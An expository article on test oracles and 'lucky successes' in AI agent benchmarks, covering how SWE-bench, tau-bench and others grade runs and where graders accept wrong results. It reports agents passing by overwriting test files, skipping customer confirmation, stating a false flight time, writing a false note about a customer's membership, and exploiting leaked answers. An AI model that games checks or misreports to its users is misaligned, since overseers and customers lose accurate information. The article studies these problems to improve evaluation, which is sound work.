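# Test Oracles, Metamorphic Testing and Lucky Successes in AI Agent Benchmarks

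## Test oracles and how agent benchmarks decide success

In software testing, a test oracle is any means of deciding whether an observed behaviour is correct. It can be a table of right answers, a written specification, a second program or a person who knows the subject. Benchmarks for AI agents need oracles too. An agent is a language model that reads a request, then repeatedly calls tools and reads their results until it stops. A benchmark gives agents a set of tasks and reports how many they completed, so somebody has to write a program that decides whether each task was completed.

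A customer asks an airline's AI agent to move a booking to a later flight on the same route. The agent looks up the reservation, searches for flights, makes the change and tells the customer that it has gone through. How could a program check that the agent did this correctly?

An agent's closing message is poor evidence that it completed its task. In an example from Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. A program could check this by comparing flight numbers in the database, which is easy and leaves little room for dispute. But an airline agent may also have to follow rules about how it makes a change. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a policy under which customers with basic economy tickets cannot change flights, while others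 can if the origin, destination and trip type stay the same. The agent must also list the details of any change and get an explicit yes from the customer before making it, which a program cannot confirm by checking the flight number.

A few terms make this easier to discuss. A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, with all its messages, tool calls and results, and the record of a run is its trajectory. The end state is what the run leaves behind: a database, a file, a change to some code. The grader is the part of the benchmark that acts as its oracle and returns pass or fail. (Anthropic's guide has "trial", "transcript" and "outcome" for run, trajectory and end state.)

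### Where the idea comes from

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the first use of the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. In 1981 Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking test output, and gave as examples tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal descriptions of requirements. In the same passage, reprinted on the testing blog DevelopSense, he counted intermediate traces and timing as test output along with the final values, whereas agent benchmarks mostly check only the final values.

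Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper on "non-testable programs" dealt with programs for which no such mechanism is available because people write them "in order to determine the answer in the first place". Testers call the general difficulty of finding a correct, complete and affordable oracle the oracle problem. Weyuker also saw a partial solution, which is that a tester can often be sure a result is wrong without knowing the right one. Michael Bolton's DevelopSense post illustrates this with the cosine function, whose values lie between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 must be wrong.

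Bolton goes further and argues that all oracles are fallible. An oracle, he says, helps testers recognise a problem, and a passed test means only that that particular oracle detected none. This is awkward for benchmarks because their main score is a count of passes.

### What an oracle judges, and the kinds there are

Barr and colleagues define a test oracle formally. They describe testing a system as applying stimuli and recording observations. Stimuli include typed input, configuration settings and the contents of a database. Observations include output, the contents of the database afterwards, running time and power consumption. A test oracle is a function *D* that maps a sequence of stimuli and observations to true or false. It need not return a verdict for every sequence, and a probabilistic version returns a number between 0 and 1.

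For the airline agent, the customer's messages and the tool results are stimuli, the agent's messages and tool calls are observations, and a whole run is one sequence. The definition allows an oracle to judge the whole sequence, but a grader that inspects only the end state is an oracle that ignores the rest of it.

The survey sorts oracles by where their information comes from. Of the 694 publications that Barr and colleagues collected for the years 1978 to 2012, 317 concern specified oracles, which judge behaviour against a formal specification. An agent example would be a line of code that raises an error whenever the agent calls the flight-change tool on a basic economy booking. (τ-bench leaves that particular check out, although its tools do return an error for a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile.)

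Another 245 concern derived oracles, which draw on other material, such as documentation, an earlier version of the system, an independent implementation or known relations between several executions. When a coding agent edits a program, the tests that the old version passed can serve as a derived oracle for the new one.

Implicit oracles, the subject of 76 publications, use knowledge that holds for nearly any program, for instance that a crash is a fault. If an agent repeats the same failing tool call until it reaches its step limit, a tester can tell that it has gone wrong without reading the airline's policy.

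The remaining 56 publications deal with cases where no automatic oracle exists and a human has to judge. This research tries to reduce the human's work. Yao and colleagues acted as human oracles for their own benchmark when they read 40 failed runs by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They traced 4 of the failures to typos or ambiguities in the task and the other 36 to the agent. Because they read only failed runs, they could not have found bad runs that the grader had passed.

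### False accepts and false rejects

Barr and colleagues define an oracle's errors by comparing it with an imaginary oracle *G*, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer. An oracle *D* is sound if everything it accepts is correct, written *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, written *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*). A false accept violates soundness, and a false reject violates completeness. The table shows both errors for a crude grader that checks only whether the booking now has the flight number that the task's author expected.

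| | The result is right | The result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader returns pass** | Correct accept: the customer is on the expected flight and paid the right amount | False accept: the customer is on the expected flight, but the agent charged the wrong card |
| **Grader returns fail** | False reject: the customer is on a different flight that suits the request equally well | Correct reject: the booking has not changed |

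According to the survey, an oracle generally cannot be both sound and complete, so benchmark designers face a trade-off. A grader that compares the entire database will catch the wrong card, but it will also fail any run that reached an acceptable outcome with slightly different entries.

The ground truth *G* can be defined over the end state or over the whole run. Suppose the agent made exactly the right change without asking the customer to confirm it, and the grader passed the run. The pass is correct if *G* covers only the end state, but it is a false accept if *G* covers the run. A run like this one, which the grader passes despite a flawed process, is called a lucky success.

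### How SWE-bench grades a code change

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a coding benchmark, from the history of open-source software. On the code-hosting site GitHub, users report bugs and request features as "issues", and developers respond with "pull requests", which are proposed changes to the code. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files.

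SWE-bench split each pull request into its tests and the gold patch, the human-written change that serves as the reference solution. It ran the tests once without the gold patch and once with it. A test that failed without the patch and passed with it is a fail-to-pass test, and one that passed both times is a pass-to-pass test. SWE-bench kept only tasks that had at least one fail-to-pass test and that installed and ran successfully, which left 2,294 tasks.

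The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, without the new tests, and produces a patch. The grader then works as follows:

1. It resets the code to its state before the fix and installs it.
2. It adds the tests from the original pull request.
3. It applies the agent's patch, with an automatic repair of the patch file if the first try fails.
4. It runs the tests and extracts the status of each one from the log.
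5. It returns a pass if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test has passed. A missing test counts as a failure.

An agent can fix the problem in its own way because the grader never compares its patch with the gold patch. To guard against false rejects, Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks whose tests call functions or classes that the gold patch introduced, because nobody could guess those names from the issue.

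The benchmark protects less well against false accepts. The median task has only one fail-to-pass test, which checks whether the agent solved the problem, and 51 pass-to-pass tests, which check whether it broke anything that the developers had thought to test. This hardly mattered in 2023, when the best model in the original experiments resolved 1.96% of the tasks, but more passes leave more room for false accepts. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller version that human reviewers screened, have since risen from 40% to over 80% in a single year.

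### How τ-bench grades a conversation

A conversation with a customer has no test suite, so Yao and colleagues had to construct a right answer for each of their tasks, 115 in a retail shop and 50 at an airline. A second language model plays the customer and follows an instruction the agent cannot see. The agent has a policy document and tools that read from or write to a database. A hidden annotation for each task lists the database changes that a correct run makes and, for some tasks, facts the agent must tell the customer.

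In one retail task the customer wants to return a water bottle and also to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, and wants to hear both amounts. The annotation lists a single change, the return of the bottle, and two figures, 54.04 and 41.64. Grading takes four steps:

1. The conversation runs until the simulated customer ends it, with a cap of 30 actions by the agent.
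2. The grader compares the final database with the one that the annotated changes would produce. If the two are identical, *r*<sub>action</sub> is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
3. The grader searches the agent's messages for the required facts, here the strings "54.04" and "41.64". If all of them appear, *r*<sub>output</sub> is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
4. The reward is the product, *r* = *r*<sub>action</sub> × *r*<sub>output</sub>, so a miss on either count gives zero.

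The agent can look up anything, in any order, and word its replies freely. An exact comparison of databases is fair only if each task has one correct end state, and the researchers put most of their effort into ensuring this. They rewrote the customer's instructions until they saw no ambiguity, for instance by specifying which payment method the customer prefers. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined the tasks it rarely or never solved.

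τ-bench calls a reward of 1 "necessary but not sufficient" for success, because the agent might issue the return without asking for confirmation, which breaks the policy but leaves the database in the same state as if it had asked. The string search only checks that the right amounts appear in the agent's replies, so an agent that mixed up the two options and told the customer that the exchange saves 54.04 and the return 41.64 would still pass.

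Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from the agent's prompt and ran the tasks again. In retail, GPT-4o's success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, though the tool descriptions still contained some of the rules, including the one about confirmation. In the airline tasks, where the rules are harder to guess, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. They infer that most of the retail successes come from using the tools in a common-sense way. A retail pass is therefore only weak evidence that the agent consulted the policy.

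The "necessary" half can also fail. The benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, keeps the general design and adds a telecom domain where, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes it, both the customer and the agent can call tools. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench after it found a loophole in the policy and got the customer a better outcome than the task allowed for. The airline policy in the original τ-bench shows how such a loophole can arise. It forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets, but it lets those customers change cabin, and it lets customers in other cabins change flights. Under a literal reading, a basic economy customer could pay for an upgrade and then move to another flight. If the task writer had assumed that the agent must refuse, the expected database would contain no change, and the grader would return a false reject.

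### Counting passes over repeated runs

Agents' results vary enough between runs that one run per task gives little information, so benchmarks often repeat each task and summarise the results in one of two ways. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. It suits work where someone can try several solutions and keep one that works. The second, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that all *k* runs succeed. Yao and colleagues proposed it for jobs like customer service, where each customer gets one run.

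If an agent attempts a task *n* times and passes *c* times, the estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)  and  pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. Say an agent passes 3 runs out of 5, and *k* is 2. There are 10 ways to pick two of the five runs. In 3 of them both runs are passes, so pass^2 is 0.3. In 1 of them both are failures, so pass@2 is 0.9. For *k* = 1 the two measures agree, at 0.6.

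On the retail tasks, GPT-4o scored about 61% for a single run and below 25% for pass^8, which requires all eight runs to succeed. The drop would have been much steeper if every task had been equally hard, because eight independent runs at 61% each would all succeed only about 2% of the time. The agent must therefore have solved some tasks nearly always and others rarely.

Pass^k and pass@k both assume that the grader's verdicts are correct. An agent that skips the confirmation on every run can have a perfect pass^8, because repeating a task reveals inconsistency but not a flaw the grader misses every time. With pass@k, each extra run adds another chance that the grader will accept a wrong result.

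### Why agents make the oracle problem harder

Agents make the oracle problem of ordinary programs harder. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same request can have many different and equally acceptable responses. Two good runs of the flight change might call different search tools, ask questions in a different order and have almost no sentences in common. A grader that accepted only one particular trajectory would fail most good runs. It therefore makes sense to check the end state, which can be the same even when the trajectories differ. However, as the paper also points out, many failures are visible only in the trajectory.

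Chance also affects test results. The same test can pass in one run and fail in the next even though nobody has changed the agent, so a developer may be unable to tell a real defect from an unlucky sample. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, add that testers cannot directly apply what they know about variation in single outputs. In an agent, each output becomes the input of the next step, so a small early difference can change the rest of the run. Testers therefore have to interpret repeated runs of an agent differently from repeated samples of a single output.

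Side effects may be the hardest part to check, because a grader can only compare what its author thought to record. Checking them is easier in τ-bench, because the six tools its airline agent can use to change anything all change the same small set of databases, and the grader compares those databases in full. But agents in real use write files, send messages and call outside services. Bolton jokes about an ordinary software product that returns the correct result and silently sends the user's name and password to a criminal. Similarly, an airline agent could move the right customer to the right flight and also email the itinerary to a stranger, and the reservations database would still match the expected one exactly.

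## What makes a success lucky

A program can execute a faulty line and still give the correct output. Software testers call this coincidental correctness. The function below, shortened from an example in Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues' *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020), has one faulty line:

```
def f(x):           # x is a positive whole number
    x = 3 * x       # fault: this should be x = 2 + x
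    return x % 4    # the remainder after dividing by 4
```

With input 4, the faulty line produces 12 instead of 6, so the function returns 0 instead of 2 and a test would fail. With input 5, the faulty line produces 15 instead of 7, but both numbers leave a remainder of 3, so the test passes. The test passes for every odd input and fails for every even one.

A test exposes a fault only if it reaches the fault, the fault corrupts the program's state (the values it holds in memory), and the corruption reaches the output. With input 5, the state is briefly wrong, but the remainder operation maps many different numbers to just four values, which removes the difference. Testers call this strong coincidental correctness. In the weak form, which occurs with input 1, the state is never wrong because 3 × 1 and 2 + 1 are both 3. A later version of the model adds a fourth condition, that the oracle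 must check the part of the result that is wrong.

### How common it is in real programs

*Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) counted such cases in 395 real bugs from six Java projects. Each bug comes with its fix and the project's own tests. For every bug, students wrote two small checkers by hand, and two of the researchers validated them. One checker recorded when a test reached the fault, and the other recorded when the state just after the fault differed from what the fixed code would have produced.

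In total, 930 tests failed. Another 35,466 corrupted the program's state but still passed, and 56,274 reached the fault without corrupting the state. These two groups made up 30% and 47% of the tests that entered a faulty method. The Closure compiler project supplied most of the tests. Even without it, tests that corrupted the state and passed outnumbered failing tests 7 to 1, compared with 38 to 1 when it is included.

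Jahangirova and colleagues used 386 bugs from the same collection and got what looks like the opposite result. They generated new tests, aiming for 1,000 executions of each fault, and compared the variables of the faulty and fixed versions at matching points. In 139,010 of 258,372 executions, the fault made a difference visible outside the method. In the rest, the state was never corrupted, so no corruption arose and then disappeared before the method finished.

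They then ran the whole Closure compiler on JavaScript files from popular projects. These inputs reached 22 of the compiler's bugs in 528 executions. In 60 of those executions (11.4%), the corruption was gone from the final output. All 60 came from four bugs.

In a side experiment on two smaller programs, Abou Assi and colleagues examined 464 passing tests with a corrupted state. In every one, the corruption outlasted the faulty method and disappeared later. Jahangirova and colleagues similarly found no cases of corruption disappearing within a single method. Both teams also found more coincidental correctness in tests that exercise more of the program.

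They disagree about how often this happens. For Closure, Abou Assi and colleagues counted 89 strong cases for every failing test, whereas Jahangirova and colleagues found that only about one corrupted execution in eight produced a correct output. The most likely explanation is that they used different oracles. Jahangirova and colleagues compared the compiler's entire output with that of the fixed version. Abou Assi and colleagues relied on the project's own tests, which may check only part of the result, and they say they did not distinguish between corruption that had vanished and corruption that the test did not check. Some of their 35,466 cases may therefore be wrong results that no test checked.

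### From programs to agents

In an agent, a bad step or a bad habit corresponds to the faulty line. Suppose an airline agent has misread the rule on baggage fees. The mistake has no effect until a customer brings a bag. The agent's plan is then wrong, but the customer may have a membership that makes the bag free anyway, so the database ends up correct. An agent's run has many steps, so it resembles a test of a whole program more than a test of one method, and an error can disappear at many points. A grader that inspects only the end state also has less information than Jahangirova and colleagues had.

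The comparison is limited in two ways. First, Abou Assi and colleagues could identify the faulty line and compare it with its fix, but nobody has a corrected copy of an agent to run alongside the original. Second, a variable that briefly holds 15 instead of 7 harms nobody, while an agent that charges a customer's card without asking has done something wrong even if the amount is right.

### Six ways to pass

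Some runs pass with a wrong result. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents on SWE-bench Verified in *AgentLens* and found patches that fixed only part of the problem but passed because the tests had gaps. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports 650 runs in which the agent's reply passed a check but its actions did not meet the task's requirements. "Lucky success" is a poor name for a partial patch that passes, because the agent did not fix the whole problem. It is an ordinary false accept, and better tests of the patch would expose it without anyone having to judge the process.

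A run can also reach the right end state by breaking a rule. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a τ-bench run by the model Kimi-K2-Thinking in which a customer moved a trip to the following day, switched to a cheaper cabin and wanted the refund on a travel certificate. The booking tool rejected the certificate, and the agent used a gift card instead without asking, although the policy requires explicit confirmation. The gift card happened to match the task's annotation, so the grader returned a pass. The agent had also told the customer that a flight left at 5 p.m. when the flight data said 11 p.m. Cao and colleagues call such runs corrupt successes and report that they make up 27% to 78% of all passes, depending on the model and the domain. These runs are lucky successes even if the agent passes every time, because the passes depend on the grader not checking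 for such violations.

In the simplest kind of lucky success, the agent makes a mistake that happens not to matter in the particular task. Suppose a customer asks to cancel "my flight", and the agent cancels the first reservation on the list without finding out which one the customer meant. If the customer has only one reservation, the end state is right, just as the faulty function returns the right answer when called with an odd number. The success is lucky even if no policy rule requires the agent to check.

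An agent can also pass by remembering or looking up the answer. Anthropic noticed that Claude had an unfair advantage on some internal tasks because it examined the git history (the record of code changes) left by earlier runs. A model might likewise reproduce a gold patch from its training data. Whether this counts as luck depends on what the benchmark is for. Looking things up is a good way to work if the information will be available in real use. But a new bug has no earlier attempts to consult, so a pass that depended on them is a lucky success.

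A success is not lucky just because the run was wasteful or unusual. In the airline tasks, Kimi-K2-Thinking often made the same tool call several times, which wasted time and money. But if the agent had the information it needed and acted on it correctly, its success was not lucky. The same is true when a coding agent rewrites a function that every other agent patched, since an unfamiliar approach can be as sound as a familiar one.

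Sahoo and colleagues call a passing coding run a "Lucky Pass" if it has a low process-quality score. Their 122 Lucky Passes include 41 partial fixes, 5 runs with excessive exploration and 15 runs that took a valid alternative approach. By the standard argued for here, up to half of the 122 should be classified as something else.

### Would the same process fail on a close variant?

The function at the start of this section succeeds on 5, but this success is lucky because the function fails on 4 and 6. Perhaps we can define an agent's success as lucky if the same process would fail on close variants of the task.

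Philosophers have studied a similar idea to explain why a lucky guess is not knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes several of them, from Bertrand Russell on, who hold that a belief that is true by luck falls short of knowledge. On Duncan Pritchard's well-known account, as summarised in Stoutenburg's *The Epistemic Analysis of Luck*, an event is lucky if it occurs in the actual world but in no more than half of the relevant nearby possible worlds. By this test the function's successes are lucky, since it fails on half of its inputs. But a tester who tried only odd numbers as variants would find no failures, so the result depends heavily on which variants count as relevant.

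Suppose an airline allows some customers to cancel a basic economy ticket, such as those who booked within the last 24hours. An agent cancels a ticket without checking eligibility, and the customer happens to have booked that morning. If 19 out of 20 customers who ask for a cancellation are eligible, the agent will reach the right end state on most variants of the task, so on Pritchard's account the success was not lucky. That seems wrong, because the agent did nothing to find out whether this customer was eligible.

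Robert Nozick's condition for knowledge works better here. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Nozick held that a person knows something by a certain method only if they would not believe it by that method were it false. The corresponding question for the agent is whether it would still have cancelled if the customer had been ineligible. The only variant that matters is therefore the one where the customer is ineligible, because the skipped check was supposed to establish eligibility. If the agent cancels there too, its original success was lucky, however rare ineligible customers are.

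The same question can also clear an agent. The agent may have read the booking date in an earlier tool result and taken it into account without mentioning it. Its trajectory might look just like a careless run, but the agent would turn the ineligible customer down. Asking it to explain itself might not settle the matter because, as *GroundEval* (2026) points out, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

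An agent might diagnose a very hard bug correctly and fix it, but manage this in only one run out of ten on the identical task. It was lucky that the good run came up, but the diagnosis in that run may have been sound. "The same process" should therefore mean the method the agent used in that run, not whatever it might do on another try. (Nozick's condition has the same restriction to a method.) This makes the definition hard to apply, because when testers change the task and run a language model again, the new run may use a different method. Testers can measure how the agent tends to behave, but they can only infer whether a particular success was lucky.

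Looked-up answers need a different kind of variant. An agent that copies from a leaked answer file will pass on every version of the task as long as the file is kept up to date, so the thing to vary is the leak. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, did this with 135 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. They ran each question in three versions:

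- The agent had only the information that the benchmark allows.
- It could also find a planted source that stated the correct answer.
- It could find the same source with a wrong answer of the same type and similar length.

Three fairly small open models scored between 19.1 and 25.9 percentage points higher with the correct answer planted than with the wrong one, so the planted value affected their success. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from correct answers helping and how much from wrong answers misleading. Because the researchers planted the answers themselves, it also doesn't show how often agents find leaks on their own. Luo and Peng stress that the comparison holds for the whole set of questions and cannot establish what caused success in any single run.

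Two more runs on τ-bench, both by OpenAI's GPT-5, pose problems for the counterfactual definition. Cao and colleagues call one of them the "Phantom Booking". A simulated customer asked to cancel a ticket that did not qualify for cancellation, then to move the flight, then to add insurance. The agent correctly refused all three requests and offered to book a new flight. The customer accepted, but the same message contained the marker that ends the conversation, so the agent could not make the booking. The grader checked that the database was unchanged, so the run passed. With one more turn, the agent would have booked the flight, which the policy allows, and the run would have failed.

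On a crude reading of the definition, this success was lucky because a tiny change would have turned the pass into a fail. But that fail would have been a false reject. The luck came from two defects in the benchmark that happened to cancel out, and the offer of a new flight was good service. So "would fail on close variants" has to mean that the agent would really get the task wrong, whatever the grader returns. (The agent did make one real mistake in this run. It transferred the customer to a human after the customer had refused a transfer, and this had no effect on the grade either.)

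In the other run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. The agent looked up the customer's profile, which listed a regular membership, but then transferred the case to a human colleague with a note describing the customer as a Gold member. The database was unchanged, as the task required. The mistake is clear without imagining a variant. Even if the agent wrote the same false note and left the database correct every time, the runs would still be bad.

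The counterfactual definition therefore covers only part of what makes a success lucky. Under a better definition, a run with a correct end state is a lucky success if the agent broke a requirement that matters in its own right, such as honesty or the customer's consent, or if the end state was correct only because of something the agent's process did nothing to ensure. Testing variants is a way to investigate the second condition. To check the first, someone has to compare the run with the requirements.

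### Why the process matters for a score

The argument against scoring outcomes alone has three premises. First, people use benchmark scores to predict how well an agent will do on future tasks. Second, how well it does on those tasks depends on its process, because the agent brings its way of working to them and the old end states are of no use there. Third, different processes can produce the same end state. If all three are true, a score that ignores the process leaves out information people need to make the prediction.

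A developer who wants one bug fixed, and who can check the patch thoroughly, isn't making a prediction and may not care whether the agent found the patch by insight or by trial and error. I see no good reply to the objection that only the artefact matters in such a case, provided the check is close to complete and the process had no side effects. But a developer who picks an agent for its SWE-bench score is making a prediction, and so is anyone who trains a model on passing runs. According to Sahoo and colleagues, several collections of training data for coding agents commonly select runs by whether they passed, so a run that blundered into a working patch becomes an example to imitate. GroundEval cites an earlier paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, for the finding that supervision based only on outcomes can reward wrong reasoning that arrives at a right answer. In customer service, the artefact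 can't be separated from the process, since much of what the customer receives is the conversation.

The second premise has some experimental support. When the models in Luo and Peng's experiment had to work from the permitted information, Qwen2.5-32B beat Qwen2.5-14B by 5.0 points. With the correct answer planted, the larger model scored 0.6 points lower, a difference too small to show that the order had reversed. A buyer who saw only the scores earned partly by copying would have learned almost nothing about which model is better at working out the answers.

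Lucky habits will keep working at the same rate if future tasks are just like the benchmark's. If 95% of customers are eligible, an agent that never checks eligibility will be right about 95% of the time, and an outcome score predicts this accurately. The prediction becomes wrong when the share of eligible customers changes. Even when the share stays the same, the score doesn't show that all the errors fall on ineligible customers, where a mistake may be expensive.

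Adding tasks to a benchmark reduces random noise, but it doesn't correct an error that favours one agent over another. Suppose one agent handles 70 out of 100 tasks properly. Another handles 60 properly and passes 10 more in which it skipped an eligibility check but the customer happened to be eligible. Both score 70%. If the customers in those 10 tasks had been ineligible, the first agent could still have scored 70%, but the second would have scored 60%. A benchmark with 10,000 tasks of the same kind would still give both agents 70%, with a smaller margin of error.

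Luck distorts rankings more when some agents benefit from it more than others. Evidence from coding agents suggests that this happens, even allowing for the breadth of the Lucky Pass label. Sahoo and colleagues found that Lucky Passes made up from 0.5% to 23.2% of passes, depending on the model. Ten of their 47 tasks accounted for 63.1% of the Lucky Passes, so a benchmark's score can depend on which tasks its designers happened to include.

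Rules about process can penalize valid solutions that the designers did not think of. Anthropic says agents regularly find such solutions, so it advises against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks and recommends looser, outcome-based checks. But both companies' examples still include checks on the process. Google's uses a second language model to judge whether the agent's steps solved the problem "successfully and safely". Anthropic's sample evaluation for a refund agent requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and limits the size of the refund.

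Requirements like these leave the agent free to do everything else however it likes. The objection is much stronger against methods that reward a run for resembling earlier successful runs. Sahoo and colleagues' Lucky Passes included 15 valid alternative approaches, which is the kind of mistake the objection predicts.

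## Partial oracles and the wrong results they accept

Many runs pass with a wrong end state because most graders are partial oracles. A partial oracle checks conditions that every correct result meets, but some wrong results meet them too.

A partial oracle is therefore complete but not sound: it produces no false rejects, but it can produce false accepts. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, observe that testers usually aim for complete oracles, and that oracles are rarely sound because they observe only part of a program's output or state. Completeness alone is worth little, since an oracle that passes everything is complete. (Some writers also use "partial oracle" for one that can give a verdict on only some inputs, which is a different limitation.)

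Suppose a program has to sort a list of numbers, and a tester wants to check its output without working out the right answer. An obvious check is that no number is larger than the one after it. The table shows four possible outputs for the input 3, 1, 2, 1.

| Output | In order? | Same numbers as the input? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 3 (correct) | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | No |
| An empty list | Yes | No |
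| 3, 1, 2, 1 | No | Yes |

The order check accepts a program that loses a repeated number, or one that returns an empty list. A second check, that the output contains each number as many times as the input does, rejects both programs. The second check is also insufficient on its own, because it accepts a program that returns its input unchanged. Together the two checks are sufficient, because only one list has the right numbers in the right order.

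Staats and colleagues show that adding conditions to an oracle never makes it catch fewer faults. But each new condition must also be necessary for correctness, or the oracle will reject some correct results. Which conditions are sufficient depends on the task. If the program sorts customers by city and must keep customers from the same city in their original order, the two checks again accept some wrong results, because neither one tests for that order.

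### Assertions, invariants and crashes

An assertion is a condition that the computer checks whenever it reaches a particular point in a program. At an airline, an assertion just after the flight-change tool could require the new flight to have the same origin and destination as the old one. An invariant, such as "no flight has more passengers than seats", has to hold throughout, whichever tool ran last. Barr and colleagues count invariants as partial oracles because any test that breaks one has revealed incorrect behaviour. An implicit check, such as "the program does not crash", rules out the fewest wrong results. An agent passes all three checks if it moves the wrong customer to another flight on the same route that has seats to spare.

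Running more tests doesn't always make up for a weak oracle. Staats and colleagues describe a small program that should return, at each step, the number it received one step earlier. It mistakenly doubles each number before storing it. The first output is always 0, as it should be, so a tester who runs all 100 possible one-step tests and looks only at the output misses the fault. The same tests expose the fault if the tester also looks at the stored number. A single random two-step test also has a 99% chance of exposing it, even if the tester looks only at the output.

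### Ten agent benchmarks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents an Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applies it to ten widely used benchmarks. Much of the checklist concerns outcome validity and task validity. A benchmark has outcome validity if its grader returns a pass exactly when the agent has completed the task. It has task validity if an agent can complete the task exactly when the agent has the ability the designers want to measure. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in outcome validity, and seven had flaws in task validity. Later versions of these benchmarks may differ.

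The clearest example of a necessary condition comes from an eleventh benchmark, CVE-Bench, which some of the same researchers had built and then repaired with the checklist. It asks agents to attack web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent puts a SLEEP command into a database query and infers hidden data from how long the website takes to reply. The grader searched the database log for a SLEEP command. Every successful attack of this kind leaves one in the log, but so does a query in which the command never runs. Counting such queries as successes inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

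KernelBench tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics processors. Its grader runs the agent's code and a reference version on arrays of random numbers and compares the results. The grader varied the numbers but not the shape of the arrays or their layout in memory, so code that fails on other shapes or layouts could pass. In some tasks, the correct output hardly depended on the numbers either. For example, one function subtracts 2 from each number and then replaces negative values with zero. If all the random numbers are below 2, the right answer is always zero, and code that returns zeros without reading its input will pass.

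To measure how often the original grader accepted wrong programs, Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws in a sample of generated programs and write a test for each flaw. They checked these tests by hand and ran them on a larger published collection. The share of correct programs was 31 percentage points lower than the share the original grader had accepted.

On WebArena, where agents use websites, the overestimate was smaller, between 1.4% and 5.2%. One task is to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The right answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the language model serving as judge accepted the answer.

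In SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. OSWorld, which tests agents on computer tasks, had false rejects because websites had changed. The changes broke 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks and lowered one agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 points. OSWorld's grader also checks only the parts of the computer that the task concerns, so an agent could complete the task, damage something else and still pass.

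### Passing by doing nothing

An agent that returns immediately, without reading anything or replying to the customer, passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench and 6% of the retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues traced this to tasks the designers had deliberately made impossible. In one, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, find that it is non-refundable and refuse.

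The expected database for this task is the original one, which the idle agent leaves untouched, and the task lists no facts that the agent must tell the customer. The idle agent therefore passes, although the customer never gets an answer. Leaving the database unchanged is necessary for a proper refusal but not sufficient. In the same way, a program that returns its list untouched passes a sorting test that checks only whether the numbers are the same.

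The idle agent's 38% beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored about 35%. Its lead grows under pass^k because it does the same thing every time and so scores 38% for any *k*, while an ordinary agent's score falls as *k* rises. Zhu and colleagues also considered an agent that copies the whole database into its reply. It scores 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks, because a few more tasks require only text that the database contains.

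Trivial agents like these cost almost nothing to run, and they give a benchmark a baseline. Suppose a real agent passes 25 of the 50 airline tasks, including all 19 that the idle agent passes. Its overall score is 50%, but it has passed only 6 of the other 31 tasks, or 19%. Subtracting the idle agent's 38 points from every score would be a mistake, though, because a capable agent may pass some of those 19 tasks by correctly refusing the customer's request. It can also fail them by giving in, which an idle agent never does. A fairer report would give separate scores for the tasks that the idle agent passes and the tasks that it fails.

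Under the checklist, benchmark designers should publish the results of trivial agents. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, had reported anything similar, and its trivial agent was a search engine. This baseline finds only the crudest gaps. An idle agent could not have exposed the missing array shapes in KernelBench, because it produces no code, and finding that kind of gap requires a result that is nearly right but still wrong.

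### Planting faults to measure an oracle

Mutation testing produces many such results. A tester copies a correct program many times, plants a small fault in each copy to make a "mutant", and runs the tests on all the mutants. The share of mutants that the tests reject is a measure of the tests' strength.

One mutant of the sorting program drops repeated numbers, a second returns an empty list, a third returns the list unchanged and a fourth sorts from largest to smallest. With the input 3, 1, 2, 1, the order check rejects only the third and fourth, which gives a score of 50%. The two checks together reject all four, which raises the score to 100%.

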